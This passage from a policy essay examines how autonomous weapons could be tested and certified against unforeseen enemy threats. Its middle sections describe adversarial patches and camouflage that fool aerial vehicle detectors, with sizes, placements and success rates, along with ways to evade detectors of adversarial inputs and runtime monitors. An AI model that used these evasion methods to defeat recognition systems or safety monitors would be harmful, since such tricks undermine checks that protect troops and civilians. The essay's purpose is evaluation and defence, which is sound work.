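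The baseline failed every time. HYDRA detected between 94 and 100 percent of these new threats and recovered much of its performance against two of them, but it rarely beat the longer-range missile. In the simpler simulator, it destroyed every target when facing the same missile but lost half the aircraft. An official who had seen only that result would have expected a success rate of 100 percent, rather than the 9 percent HYDRA achieved in the more complex simulator.

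HYDRA's recovery also depended on its designers' foresight. They had chosen by hand the five features of the model that it could change, including missile range, the target's toughness and zones of bad weather. So the surprises in the table were new values of features the designers had already thought of. When an unexpected enemy fighter appeared in the simpler simulator, HYDRA often attributed the losses to a longer-range missile, and its new route happened to avoid the fighter as well. None of the five features matched a jammer or a false target.

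Repairs came only after a battle, so the enemy succeeded at least once before any repair. An army with hundreds of cheap drones might accept that if someone learns what happened to the first ones.

HYDRA's caution had a price in ordinary battles too. In the missile-range campaigns, it raised false alarms at a rate of 22 percent and destroyed only 78 percent of its targets before anything had changed. The two figures add up to 100, so the false alarms probably explain the missed targets. If u is the share of battles with the longer-range missile, the two agents destroy these shares of their targets:

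HYDRA: 0.78(1 − u) + 0.09u

Baseline: 1 − u

HYDRA does better only if u is above about 71 percent. For the harder target, the threshold is 21 percent. HYDRA saves more aircraft from the longer-range missile at any value of u, so the choice depends on how much an aircraft is worth compared with a target. Chao and colleagues say their model did not yet account for all the ordinary variation in the realistic simulator, so a later version may raise fewer false alarms.

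### Fooling the camera

An enemy can use a printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, to present an unfamiliar threat to a weapon that finds its targets by camera. An algorithm optimizes the pattern to make a neural network miss or misread an object. Patches can work very well on digital images, but a patch printed and fixed to a vehicle may not work when seen from the air.

Woo and Lee (2026) carried out this process in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, with full access to the detector they were attacking. On digital images, strips around a car worked best and cut the detector's confidence that it was seeing an object by up to 86 percent. In real photographs, a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 meters on the roof worked better, reducing the confidence score to 20 to 34 percent of its normal value. A score of 0.90 would fall to between 0.18 and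 0.31, so a detector that reports only objects scoring above 0.5 would miss the car. Lowering that threshold to 0.15 would detect the car again but also produce more false targets.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, got much weaker results. They limited their decals to colors that a particular printer could produce and to the size of a flat panel on a vehicle. They also compared each decal with a control of the same size, and found that much of the apparent effect on detectors came from putting any object on the roof. After this correction, the simulated decals succeeded at most 2.6 percent of the time against object detectors. They did better against some programs that label every pixel of an image, with a simulated rate of about 12 percent in the case used for comparison with the physical test. The physical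 test found no effect, but it could rule out only rates above 13.3 percent. (No successes in 21 independent trials would give the same limit at 95 percent confidence.)

Tests on scale models produced the highest success rates. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports that camouflage on a 1:18 model car succeeded 66 to 73 percent of the time against three groups of image models. It attributes the decline from simulation mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100 percent success with an 18-centimeter printed car in front of projected photographs, but on very few images. Neither experiment included the distance, haze and vibration of a real flight.

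Earlier work is just as divided. Shrestha and colleagues cite one group that fooled an overhead detector with patches on and near real cars, and another that found such attacks much harder than expected. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) attributes the poor physical performance of older camouflage methods partly to unrealistic training images. A simulated patch can therefore make a weapon look more vulnerable than it is, and a program that relied on simulation alone might spend money defending against patterns that no printer can reproduce.

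People can also deceive a detector without using an algorithm. Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a detector that DARPA built to spot approaching people. Engineers spent six days training it on a group of Marines walking around in front of it, then challenged eight Marines to approach and touch it without being detected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and one dressed as a fir tree. A human sentry would probably have noticed the Marines under the box. However, the story is an anecdote from a participant, with no published test record, and the detector may have been an early version.

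Bastian (2025), the manager of a newer DARPA program, wrote in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings, and that most academic work ignored the full system around the image model. SABER planned for a red team to attack a self-driving ground vehicle and then an autonomous drone, using physical tricks, cyberattacks and electronic warfare together. The program would measure how much speed the vehicle lost and how often the drone's missions failed. The red team's score would also include the time and money each attack required, which would help show whether a real enemy could use it.

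### Alarms and backups

One of several ways to limit the damage when a weapon meets something new is a detector for unfamiliar inputs. It scores each image or signal, for example by how far the network's internal response is from its responses to training data, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more new threats but produces more false alarms. HYDRA and the Monopoly agent used other methods, but their results show the same trade-off. One caught nearly everything but lost targets to false alarms, while the other missed at least half of the new objects and actions.

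Deception is especially hard for these detectors to catch because a good decoy looks familiar. An inflatable tank is meant to resemble the tanks in the training data, and a cardboard box on a road is not unusual. An enemy can also design an attack to avoid triggering the detector. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated all ten published methods they examined for detecting adversarial images. They worked with digital images, so their attacks did not have to work after printing, but the result is a strong reason not to rely on a detector tested only against attacks designed without knowledge of it.

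Another protection is a runtime monitor, a simple program that checks a complex one and hands control to a backup when the weapon is about to break a rule. American F-16s have carried such a system since 2014. If it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes over from the pilot, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. This works well because the danger is easy to define and, unlike an adversary, doesn't adapt. "Do not attack a decoy" is much harder to turn into a rule that a simple program can check. A monitor also depends on its inputs. If false GPS signals shift a drone's calculated position by two kilometers, a monitor that uses that position may not detect that the drone has left its permitted area.

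Electronic warfare systems can try to counter a new threat rather than retreat from it. A "cognitive" jammer learns from what it encounters instead of relying only on stored responses. In a 2022 article in Mobility Engineering Technology, Jeremy Twaits of the test-equipment maker NI writes that such a system is very hard to test, because the possible test cases are unlimited and it must handle threats that nobody has seen. He suggests testing it the way one would test a chess player, in games against plausible opponents. That seems right, but someone still has to build the opponents, and the article gives no success rates.

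Developers can also vary training conditions so that real ones differ less from what the software was trained on. Aerospace America describes a project in which test pilot students and Lockheed Martin trained software to evade missiles in randomized simulations, then flew it on the X-62A in 2025 to show that skills learned this way would transfer to live flight. Randomizing a missile's speed and turning ability prepares the software for a faster or more agile missile, but not for a kind of sensor or decoy that the simulation lacks.

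Finally, a person can intervene if the weapon has a working link and there is enough time. This is harder when many weapons share the same software, because they can all raise an alarm at once. Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones and needs 30 seconds to judge each alarm. The operator can manage alarms that come one at a time, but if all 20 drones meet the same new decoy at once, the last one waits ten minutes for an answer. The operator may also accept the machine's mistake, as happened when a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003.

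### What an abort gives the enemy

The backup is often a rule to abort the attack and return. This protects bystanders and saves the aircraft, but the target survives, so the defender achieves its goal.

Chao and colleagues' experiment shows both effects. In one set of campaigns, the surprise was a protected object, such as a civilian site, close to the target. The baseline destroyed the protected object in every battle. HYDRA, which the designers had told to abort in such cases, destroyed it in 5 percent of battles, and reports revealed the mistake afterward. It also destroyed the target in only 5 percent. An enemy who understood the rule could defend a radar station by putting something that looked like a clinic beside it. Aborting may still be right, and the law may require it, but the rule would give the enemy an easy, repeatable countermeasure.

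A score that gives credit for safe aborts can hide how often an agent fails to destroy its target. Chadwick and colleagues give an agent 1 point for destroying the target without losses, 0.5 for a safe abort and 0 for failing. An agent that succeeds in 40 missions out of 100 and aborts the other 60 scores 0.70. That is a reasonable way to reward research on caution, but a commander who needs the targets destroyed would succeed in only 40 percent of missions. A safe abort adds nothing to q, the success rate against unmodeled threats in the formula for overall success, though it does support the separate claim that the weapon will not harm the wrong people.

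### Crews were surprised too

Human crews have a mixed record against new threats. Chadwick and colleagues use the 1999 air war over Kosovo as an example of military novelty. Serbian forces relied heavily on missiles and guns and controlled their radar emissions in ways NATO had not expected. Allied aircraft flew higher than planned, which kept crews safer but made targets harder to find. This was a human version of the partial abort. Chao and colleagues cite the Soviet missile that shot down an American U-2, which planners had believed flew too high to reach. The SA-6 missile also surprised Israeli crews in 1973.

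But the crews in Kosovo changed their methods during the campaign, and no one had to list missile range first as something they could reconsider. A pilot can also invent a response mid-flight and describe it to others that evening. HYDRA could revise only its five chosen features, and only between battles. Holder and colleagues similarly write that AI can fail where people adapt robustly.

A fair comparison would test crewed and autonomous aircraft against the same hidden threats, but no such test seems to be public. The historical cases favor people because the crews who adapted best were the ones who survived to report what happened. They also leave out the losses suffered while learning. An air force that loses 100 drones while working out what an enemy has changed is much better off than one that loses 100 crews.

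### One flaw in a hundred drones

In the earlier example of 100 drones that each have an 80 percent chance of resisting a new decoy, shared software means that either all of them get through or none do. A buyer could reduce the risk of total failure by splitting the fleet between two independently developed programs, each with the same 80 percent chance. All 100 drones then get through with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. Exactly 50 get through with a probability of 32 percent, and none with a probability of 4 percent. Whether the split helps depends on how many drones the mission needs:

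| Fleet | Chance that at least 40 get through | Chance that at least 60 get through |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| One shared program | 80% | 80% |
| Two programs, 50 drones each | 96% | 64% |

Splitting the drones between two programs clearly helps a mission that needs 40 drones but hurts one that needs 60. The benefit shrinks if the two programs share a weakness, as they may when trained on similar data.

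If 100 identical drones all succeed against one new decoy, testers learn a lot about that decoy but very little about how the fleet would handle the next one, because the drones share the same flaws. With the same number of flights, testers could fly ten sorties against each of ten different decoys and learn much more about how the fleet handles surprises.

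## How much credit simulated results should carry against an adaptive enemy

In the earlier example, with p = 0.95 against modeled threats and an unmodeled share u of 0.20, simulation alone guarantees an overall success rate of only 76 percent, 14 points short of the required 90. An official deciding whether to approve this weapon needs a rule for handling that gap. Five candidate rules follow, and they can be combined.

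### No credit for claims about an enemy

The strictest rule gives simulated results no weight in any claim about performance against an enemy, though they could still support claims about fuel consumption or stability in wind. Its supporters can argue that a simulated success rate measures performance against tactics the enemy has good reason to abandon, and that officials who see a precise number tend to believe it despite any caveats.

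The program would then need live evidence for every such claim. To show a success rate of at least 90 percent with 95 percent confidence, a weapon has to succeed in 29 live trials in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If testers want the same assurance for each of the 12 combinations of three jammers, two kinds of terrain, and day or night, they need 348 flights without a failure. That is feasible for a drone that costs a few thousand dollars but far too expensive for a cruise missile.

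The rule's main weakness is that live tests also leave out unmodeled threats, so it discards evidence about p without gaining any about q, the success rate against those threats. It would also leave some known threats unexamined, such as the dense air defenses that the F-35's testers could reproduce only in a simulator. A milder version would ignore simulated passes but count simulated failures, which are more informative.

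### Full credit inside a declared set of threats

Under one possible rule, the program lists the threats for which it has validated models. Simulated results get full credit against those threats and none against others. This is close to current accreditation rules, which approve a simulation only for a stated region of the operating envelope.

The certificate's list of threats has to be exact. An entry for GPS jamming, for example, needs the type of signal and the number, power and distance of the jammers. The certificate could then read "95 percent against the listed threats, unknown against others." If the Excalibur shell had come with a certificate stating the strongest jamming in its tests, advisers could have compared that level with what they measured in Ukraine.

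*Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, which may include models of enemy threats. This would make such lists easier to produce. Programs wouldn't each have to build their own simulated jammers, and officials could compare two weapons tested against the same ones. But weapons designed with the same models will share their omissions, so one enemy invention might defeat several weapons at once.

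The official still has to decide whether to field the weapon, and the rule provides no estimate for engagements outside the list. The rule also rewards a short, easy list. A weapon that beats three weak jammers gets a cleaner certificate than one that beats 30 of 35 strong ones, so someone outside the program should write the list.

### Different credit for different claims

A third approach sets simulation credit claim by claim, according to how much an enemy can affect each one. One plausible division is:

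| Claim | Simulation credit | Live evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| The drone flies safely in rough weather | High | Enough flights to confirm the flight model |
| It navigates under jamming | Moderate, for known kinds of signal | Laboratory tests with the real receiver, and some jammed flights |
| It recognizes the right targets | Low | Trials of the real sensor against decoys, camouflage and civilian vehicles |
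| It beats an opponent who chooses his own tactics | Very low for passes, high for failures | Free play and blind trials |

Target recognition ranks low because patterns that fool a detector in digital images often behave differently on the roof of a real car.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes two methods that fit this approach. In task-based certification, testers approve a system for one task at a time, much as trainers qualify human operators, and withhold approval for tasks where it hasn't proved trustworthy. A drone might qualify for reconnaissance first and for attacks on radars much later. The other method is the assurance case, a structured argument in which a team breaks a broad claim into narrower ones, attaches evidence to each, and records "defeaters", or reasons the claim might be false. One defeater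 for the claim about jamming is that the enemy may use a signal missing from the team's library, which more runs of the same simulation can't rule out.

The guidebook is advice rather than a directive. It lists simulation among the evidence for an assurance case but doesn't specify how much weight to give it relative to live testing, and it concedes that overall confidence in such a case can be hard to assess.

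Porter and colleagues propose a related strategy for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. They compare it to training medical residents. The armed forces would first field the least risky capability, under supervision, while the system records what it would have done with the riskier ones. A reconnaissance drone could log the vehicles it would have attacked, and analysts could later check what those vehicles were. The logs would come from real places with real decoys, so they would contain some evidence about q. The logs might still overstate how well the system would perform, since an enemy has less reason to deceive a drone that isn't shooting.

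Claim-by-claim credit is limited because a mission usually needs all the claims to hold. If safe flight, navigation and recognition succeed independently 99, 95 and 90 percent of the time, all three succeed together about 85 percent of the time. If nobody knows how the drone will fare against an opponent who is free to adapt, mission success could be anywhere from 0 to about 85 percent, however well the other claims are supported. The functions also affect one another. For example, false satellite signals can cause a stable drone to fly into a hillside.

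### Credit that expires

Because the enemy keeps changing, officials could also put an end date on simulation credit, or cancel it when troops meet a new threat.

A fixed expiry date is simple but hard to choose. In the earlier illustrative model of adaptation, with a time constant of 12 weeks, the unmodeled share grows from zero to 20 percent in 2.7 weeks. With a constant of one year, it takes about 12 weeks. An official who wanted to keep the guaranteed success rate above 76 percent would have to renew the certificate at those intervals, and few programs could run a proper test that often. Porter and colleagues want testers to measure how quickly the enemy develops exploits and friendly forces develop counters, which would at least give officials a basis for the date.

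Cancelling the credit when a new threat appears avoids needless retests, but somebody has to notice the threat. The program would need recorders on its weapons, analysts to examine losses, and an official with authority to withdraw the credit. In peacetime, an enemy can prevent the cancellation by hiding his best jammer. The Department of Defense's guidebook offers a partial remedy. It recommends continuous monitoring of fielded systems and dedicated red teams (groups that play the enemy) to attack them. If a red team succeeds, the program could cancel the credit before a war exposes the weakness.

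The main weakness appears once fighting starts, because an army can't ground its drones mid-battle to wait for new tests. If it did, an enemy could disarm it by displaying a new jammer or a convincing fake. When credit lapses, commanders should therefore change how they use the weapon and how many they send, but they shouldn't automatically be forbidden to use it.

### Credit that depends on blind trials

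Unlike these approaches, blind trials produce a lot of information about q. Under the last rule, officials credit the simulated success rate towards the overall requirement only if the weapon also does well against threats that an independent team has withheld from the weapon's developers. DARPA's SAIL-ON program separated designers from testers in a similar way, so the arrangement can work, at least for software agents.

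Suppose the weapon wins ten out of ten blind trials. If its true success rate against such threats is q, the chance of ten wins is q¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

q = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74.

With any lower q, ten straight wins would happen less than 5 percent of the time, so 0.74 is a 95 percent lower confidence bound. Putting it into the earlier formula for overall success gives a new floor:

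p(1 − u) + u × 0.74 = 0.76 + 0.15 = 0.91.

The weapon now meets the 90 percent requirement. Ten trials have raised the floor by 15 points, which a million more simulated runs could not do. Other results change the floor as follows:

| Blind trials won | Lower bound on q | Floor on overall success, if u = 0.20 | Largest u that still meets 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None held | 0 | 0.76 | 5% |
| 8 of 10 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 11% |
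| 9 of 10 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 15% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 24% |
| 30 of 30 | 0.90 | 0.94 | Any share |

The trials don't measure u, the unmodeled share, so an official still has to assume a value. But the assumption matters less than before, because after ten wins the weapon can tolerate a share of 24 percent instead of 5 percent.

The program needs a different threat for every trial, because repeated flights against one decoy reveal little about another. The independent team also needs its own engineers, money for equipment, and time on a range or with the weapon's real sensors in a laboratory.

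Good weapons often fail tests that have few trials. A weapon with q = 0.80 has an overall success rate of 92 percent, which meets the requirement, but it would win ten trials in a row only 11 percent of the time. If testers planned 14 trials and allowed one loss, a pass would still support a q of 0.70, the minimum required, and the same weapon would pass about 20 percent of the time. A program with a weapon only slightly better than the requirement would have to pay for many more trials to prove it.

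Testers also have to count every attempt. A weapon with a q of 0.74 has a 5 percent chance of ten straight wins. If its developers can make repairs after a failed set and try again with ten new threats, for up to five sets in all, the chance of at least one perfect set rises to 23 percent even if the repairs achieve nothing. Each threat can be used in a blind test only once, because the developers learn about it from the trial. They can then add it to the simulation, so even a failed set shrinks the unmodeled share a little.

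### Whether the blind threats resemble the enemy's

The floor of 0.91 depends on the assumption that the independent team's threats are a fair sample of the surprises the enemy will use. Let r be the share of those surprises that resemble the team's threats, and assume the weapon loses to all the others. The floor becomes

0.76 + 0.20 × 0.74 × r.

If r is 50 percent, the floor is 0.83. Keeping it at 0.90 requires an r of about 95 percent, and r would have to be at least 70 percent even if the weapon won an unlimited number of blind trials.

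There are several reasons to doubt that r is so high. The team probably reads the same intelligence as the developers and trained in the same armed forces. It has a few weeks and must obey the range's safety rules, while an enemy may have years and isn't bound by those rules. An enemy also drops countermeasures that fail, so the ones he keeps aren't a random selection. The Department of Defense acknowledges part of the problem in its guidebook, where it lists as one limit of adversarial testing that assumptions about the adversary may not match real threats.

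The trials can also underestimate q. A team with a copy of the weapon's software may find attacks that no real enemy would discover, as the researchers who attacked the Go program KataGo did with unlimited practice games. Underestimating q is the safer mistake if the purpose is a guarantee, so it makes sense to give the team more access than an enemy is likely to have.

The armed forces can also recruit opponents with different experience. In a ten-day US Army exercise at Hohenfels in Germany, drone operators from a Ukrainian combat regiment supported the opposing force, according to TechRadar's *'A masterclass in sensor-to-shooter kill chain management'*. American crews hid their vehicles under vegetation but lost some of them in the simulated fighting, though the company's commander disputes reports that the drones overwhelmed his unit. The exercise tested troops and tactics and didn't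 certify a weapon, but it shows that an army can find opponents who haven't learned its habits. Still, Ukrainian operators know the war in Ukraine best, and another enemy may fight differently.

Common threat models of the kind CNAS recommends would make blind trials harder to arrange, because developers can't be surprised by a model they already have. The Pentagon could share most of its library and reserve the rest for the independent team. CNAS also recommends that test safety policies account for the different risk to human life when a system has no crew, which would help because it might allow the team to run riskier tests on a live range.

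### The Drone Dominance trials

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance program comes closest to applying such a rule on a large scale. It is a two-year, $1.1 billion effort to buy cheap one-way attack drones. Companies win orders through live competitions called Gauntlets, in which troops fly the drones. Most of the designs are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a camera. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) describes one winner, the Neros Archer, as able to fly itself to a target an operator has selected, which makes it semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions.

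The first Gauntlet took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in early 2026. Zoldi's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* reports that about 60 operators flew roughly 800 sorties and answered questions such as whether they would take the drone to battle. Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* reports that the long-range targets were in a "non-jamming environment", although Zoldi notes that the pine canopy unintentionally weakened radio signals. Skycutter, a British company whose drone can fly on a fiber-optic cable, won with 99.3 points to 87.5 for Neros, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). The Pentagon ordered about 30,000 drones from 11 companies.

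The organizers planned a harder second round. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* describes unscripted missions, moving targets and continuous electronic warfare against radio links and satellite navigation. Zoldi reports that a Pentagon counter-drone task force was to act as the red team throughout the missions. The event was held at Fort Carson, Colorado, in August. ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*, published afterward, described separate lanes for counter-drone systems, so the jamming may have been less continuous than the organizers had announced.

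Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone from 19 companies, or about 81 sorties per type. All 11 long-range types reached 15 kilometers, whereas only 24 percent of the drones in the first round had reached 10 kilometers. The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the leading companies, including 14,000 from Neros, with larger orders for higher scores.

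These figures measure range and rank but don't include a success rate under jamming. If the jamming was confined to separate lanes, the drones may have flown their 15 kilometers without it. Skycutter fell to fourth place in the long-range category and missed the top five in close quarters. The change in threats may have contributed to these results, but the missions and many of the competitors had changed too.

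Phantom Defense, a Ukrainian maker of jammers, was one of the three companies that supplied the opposition, according to 24tv.ua's *Украинские силы РЭБ подавляли сигналы дронов на военной базе США*. It brought several jammers and equipment for intercepting video signals. It reported jamming drones successfully but didn't publish how many or what share. Its involvement is an advantage over a test in which the program office writes its own threats. But Phantom Defense builds jammers to protect Ukrainian units, so they may not resemble the Russian or Chinese jammers that American drones might face.

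It is also unclear whether the event was a blind trial. Companies knew months in advance that they would face jamming, and public accounts don't show whether the organizers withheld the frequencies and equipment. Hundreds of sorties against three suppliers' jammers would give a precise success rate against those jammers, but would count as far fewer independent trials for estimating q. To apply the blind-trial rule, the program would have to record which threat each drone faced, whether the drone's maker knew about it, and whether the drone hit its target. The program may already have these records, but the public sees only a leaderboard.

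### The cost of too little credit

A rule that undervalues simulation also gets people killed if troops have to fight without a weapon that would have worked. Porter and colleagues warn testers that "we cannot wait for perfect solutions", because the armed forces keep buying autonomous systems whether or not good test methods exist. In Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, Owen West said adversaries were expanding their drone technology and industries "at an alarming rate". West was then director of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that runs Drone Dominance with its test resource center. The pressure has since grown. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of November 30, 2026, set October 1, 2027, as the date for a new Autonomous Warfare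 Command to reach initial capability.

An enemy who fields a weapon first gains a few months of superiority. His troops also learn how to use the weapon, his engineers see how it fails, and he can sometimes choose when to fight. A side that waits for a better certificate gets its combat data later, and combat data is the best evidence about q that anyone can get.

Drone Dominance shows that live trials needn't be slow when the weapon is cheap. The program was announced in December 2025, held a live competition in February, and runs on six-month cycles. Some of the delay that followed came from a parts shortage, rather than testing, that held up deliveries from the first round (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). But most commercial firms can't get test space with battlefield conditions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like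 conditions for drone testing*). If every program needed live jamming before it could earn any credit, many would have to wait for a range.

Giving simulated results too little credit also narrows what testers examine. A program with money for 100 live flights can cover perhaps a few dozen combinations of jammer, weather and terrain. Testers can simulate hundreds of thousands of combinations and use the results to choose which ones to fly. If simulated results receive no credit, a program manager short of money will cut the simulations first, and testers will choose live flights by guessing which conditions are important.

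The most defensible rule therefore combines several of the five. Officials would give simulation high credit for claims an enemy can't easily affect. For other claims, they would credit simulation against a declared list of threats, require blind trials before using the result as an overall forecast, and review the credit when a new threat appears. Blind trials might take a few weeks for a cheap drone. For an expensive missile, much of the work would have to be done in a laboratory with the real seeker, and officials should accept a weaker guarantee or a narrower certificate.

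The guarantee required also depends on how well troops' current weapon performs. If it succeeds 40 percent of the time, a new one with a floor of 76 percent is worth fielding at once, and the blind trials can continue while troops use it. But the 76 percent assumes that u is 0.20. If u is 0.60, the floor is 38 percent, and the official can no longer be sure that the new weapon is an improvement. The comparison also covers only effectiveness. A drone that misses more often than expected wastes money and opportunities, but one that a new decoy can turn against friendly troops or civilians does harm that a higher hit rate doesn't offset. Officials therefore have good reason to wait for the blind trials before accepting a claim that decoys can't do this.
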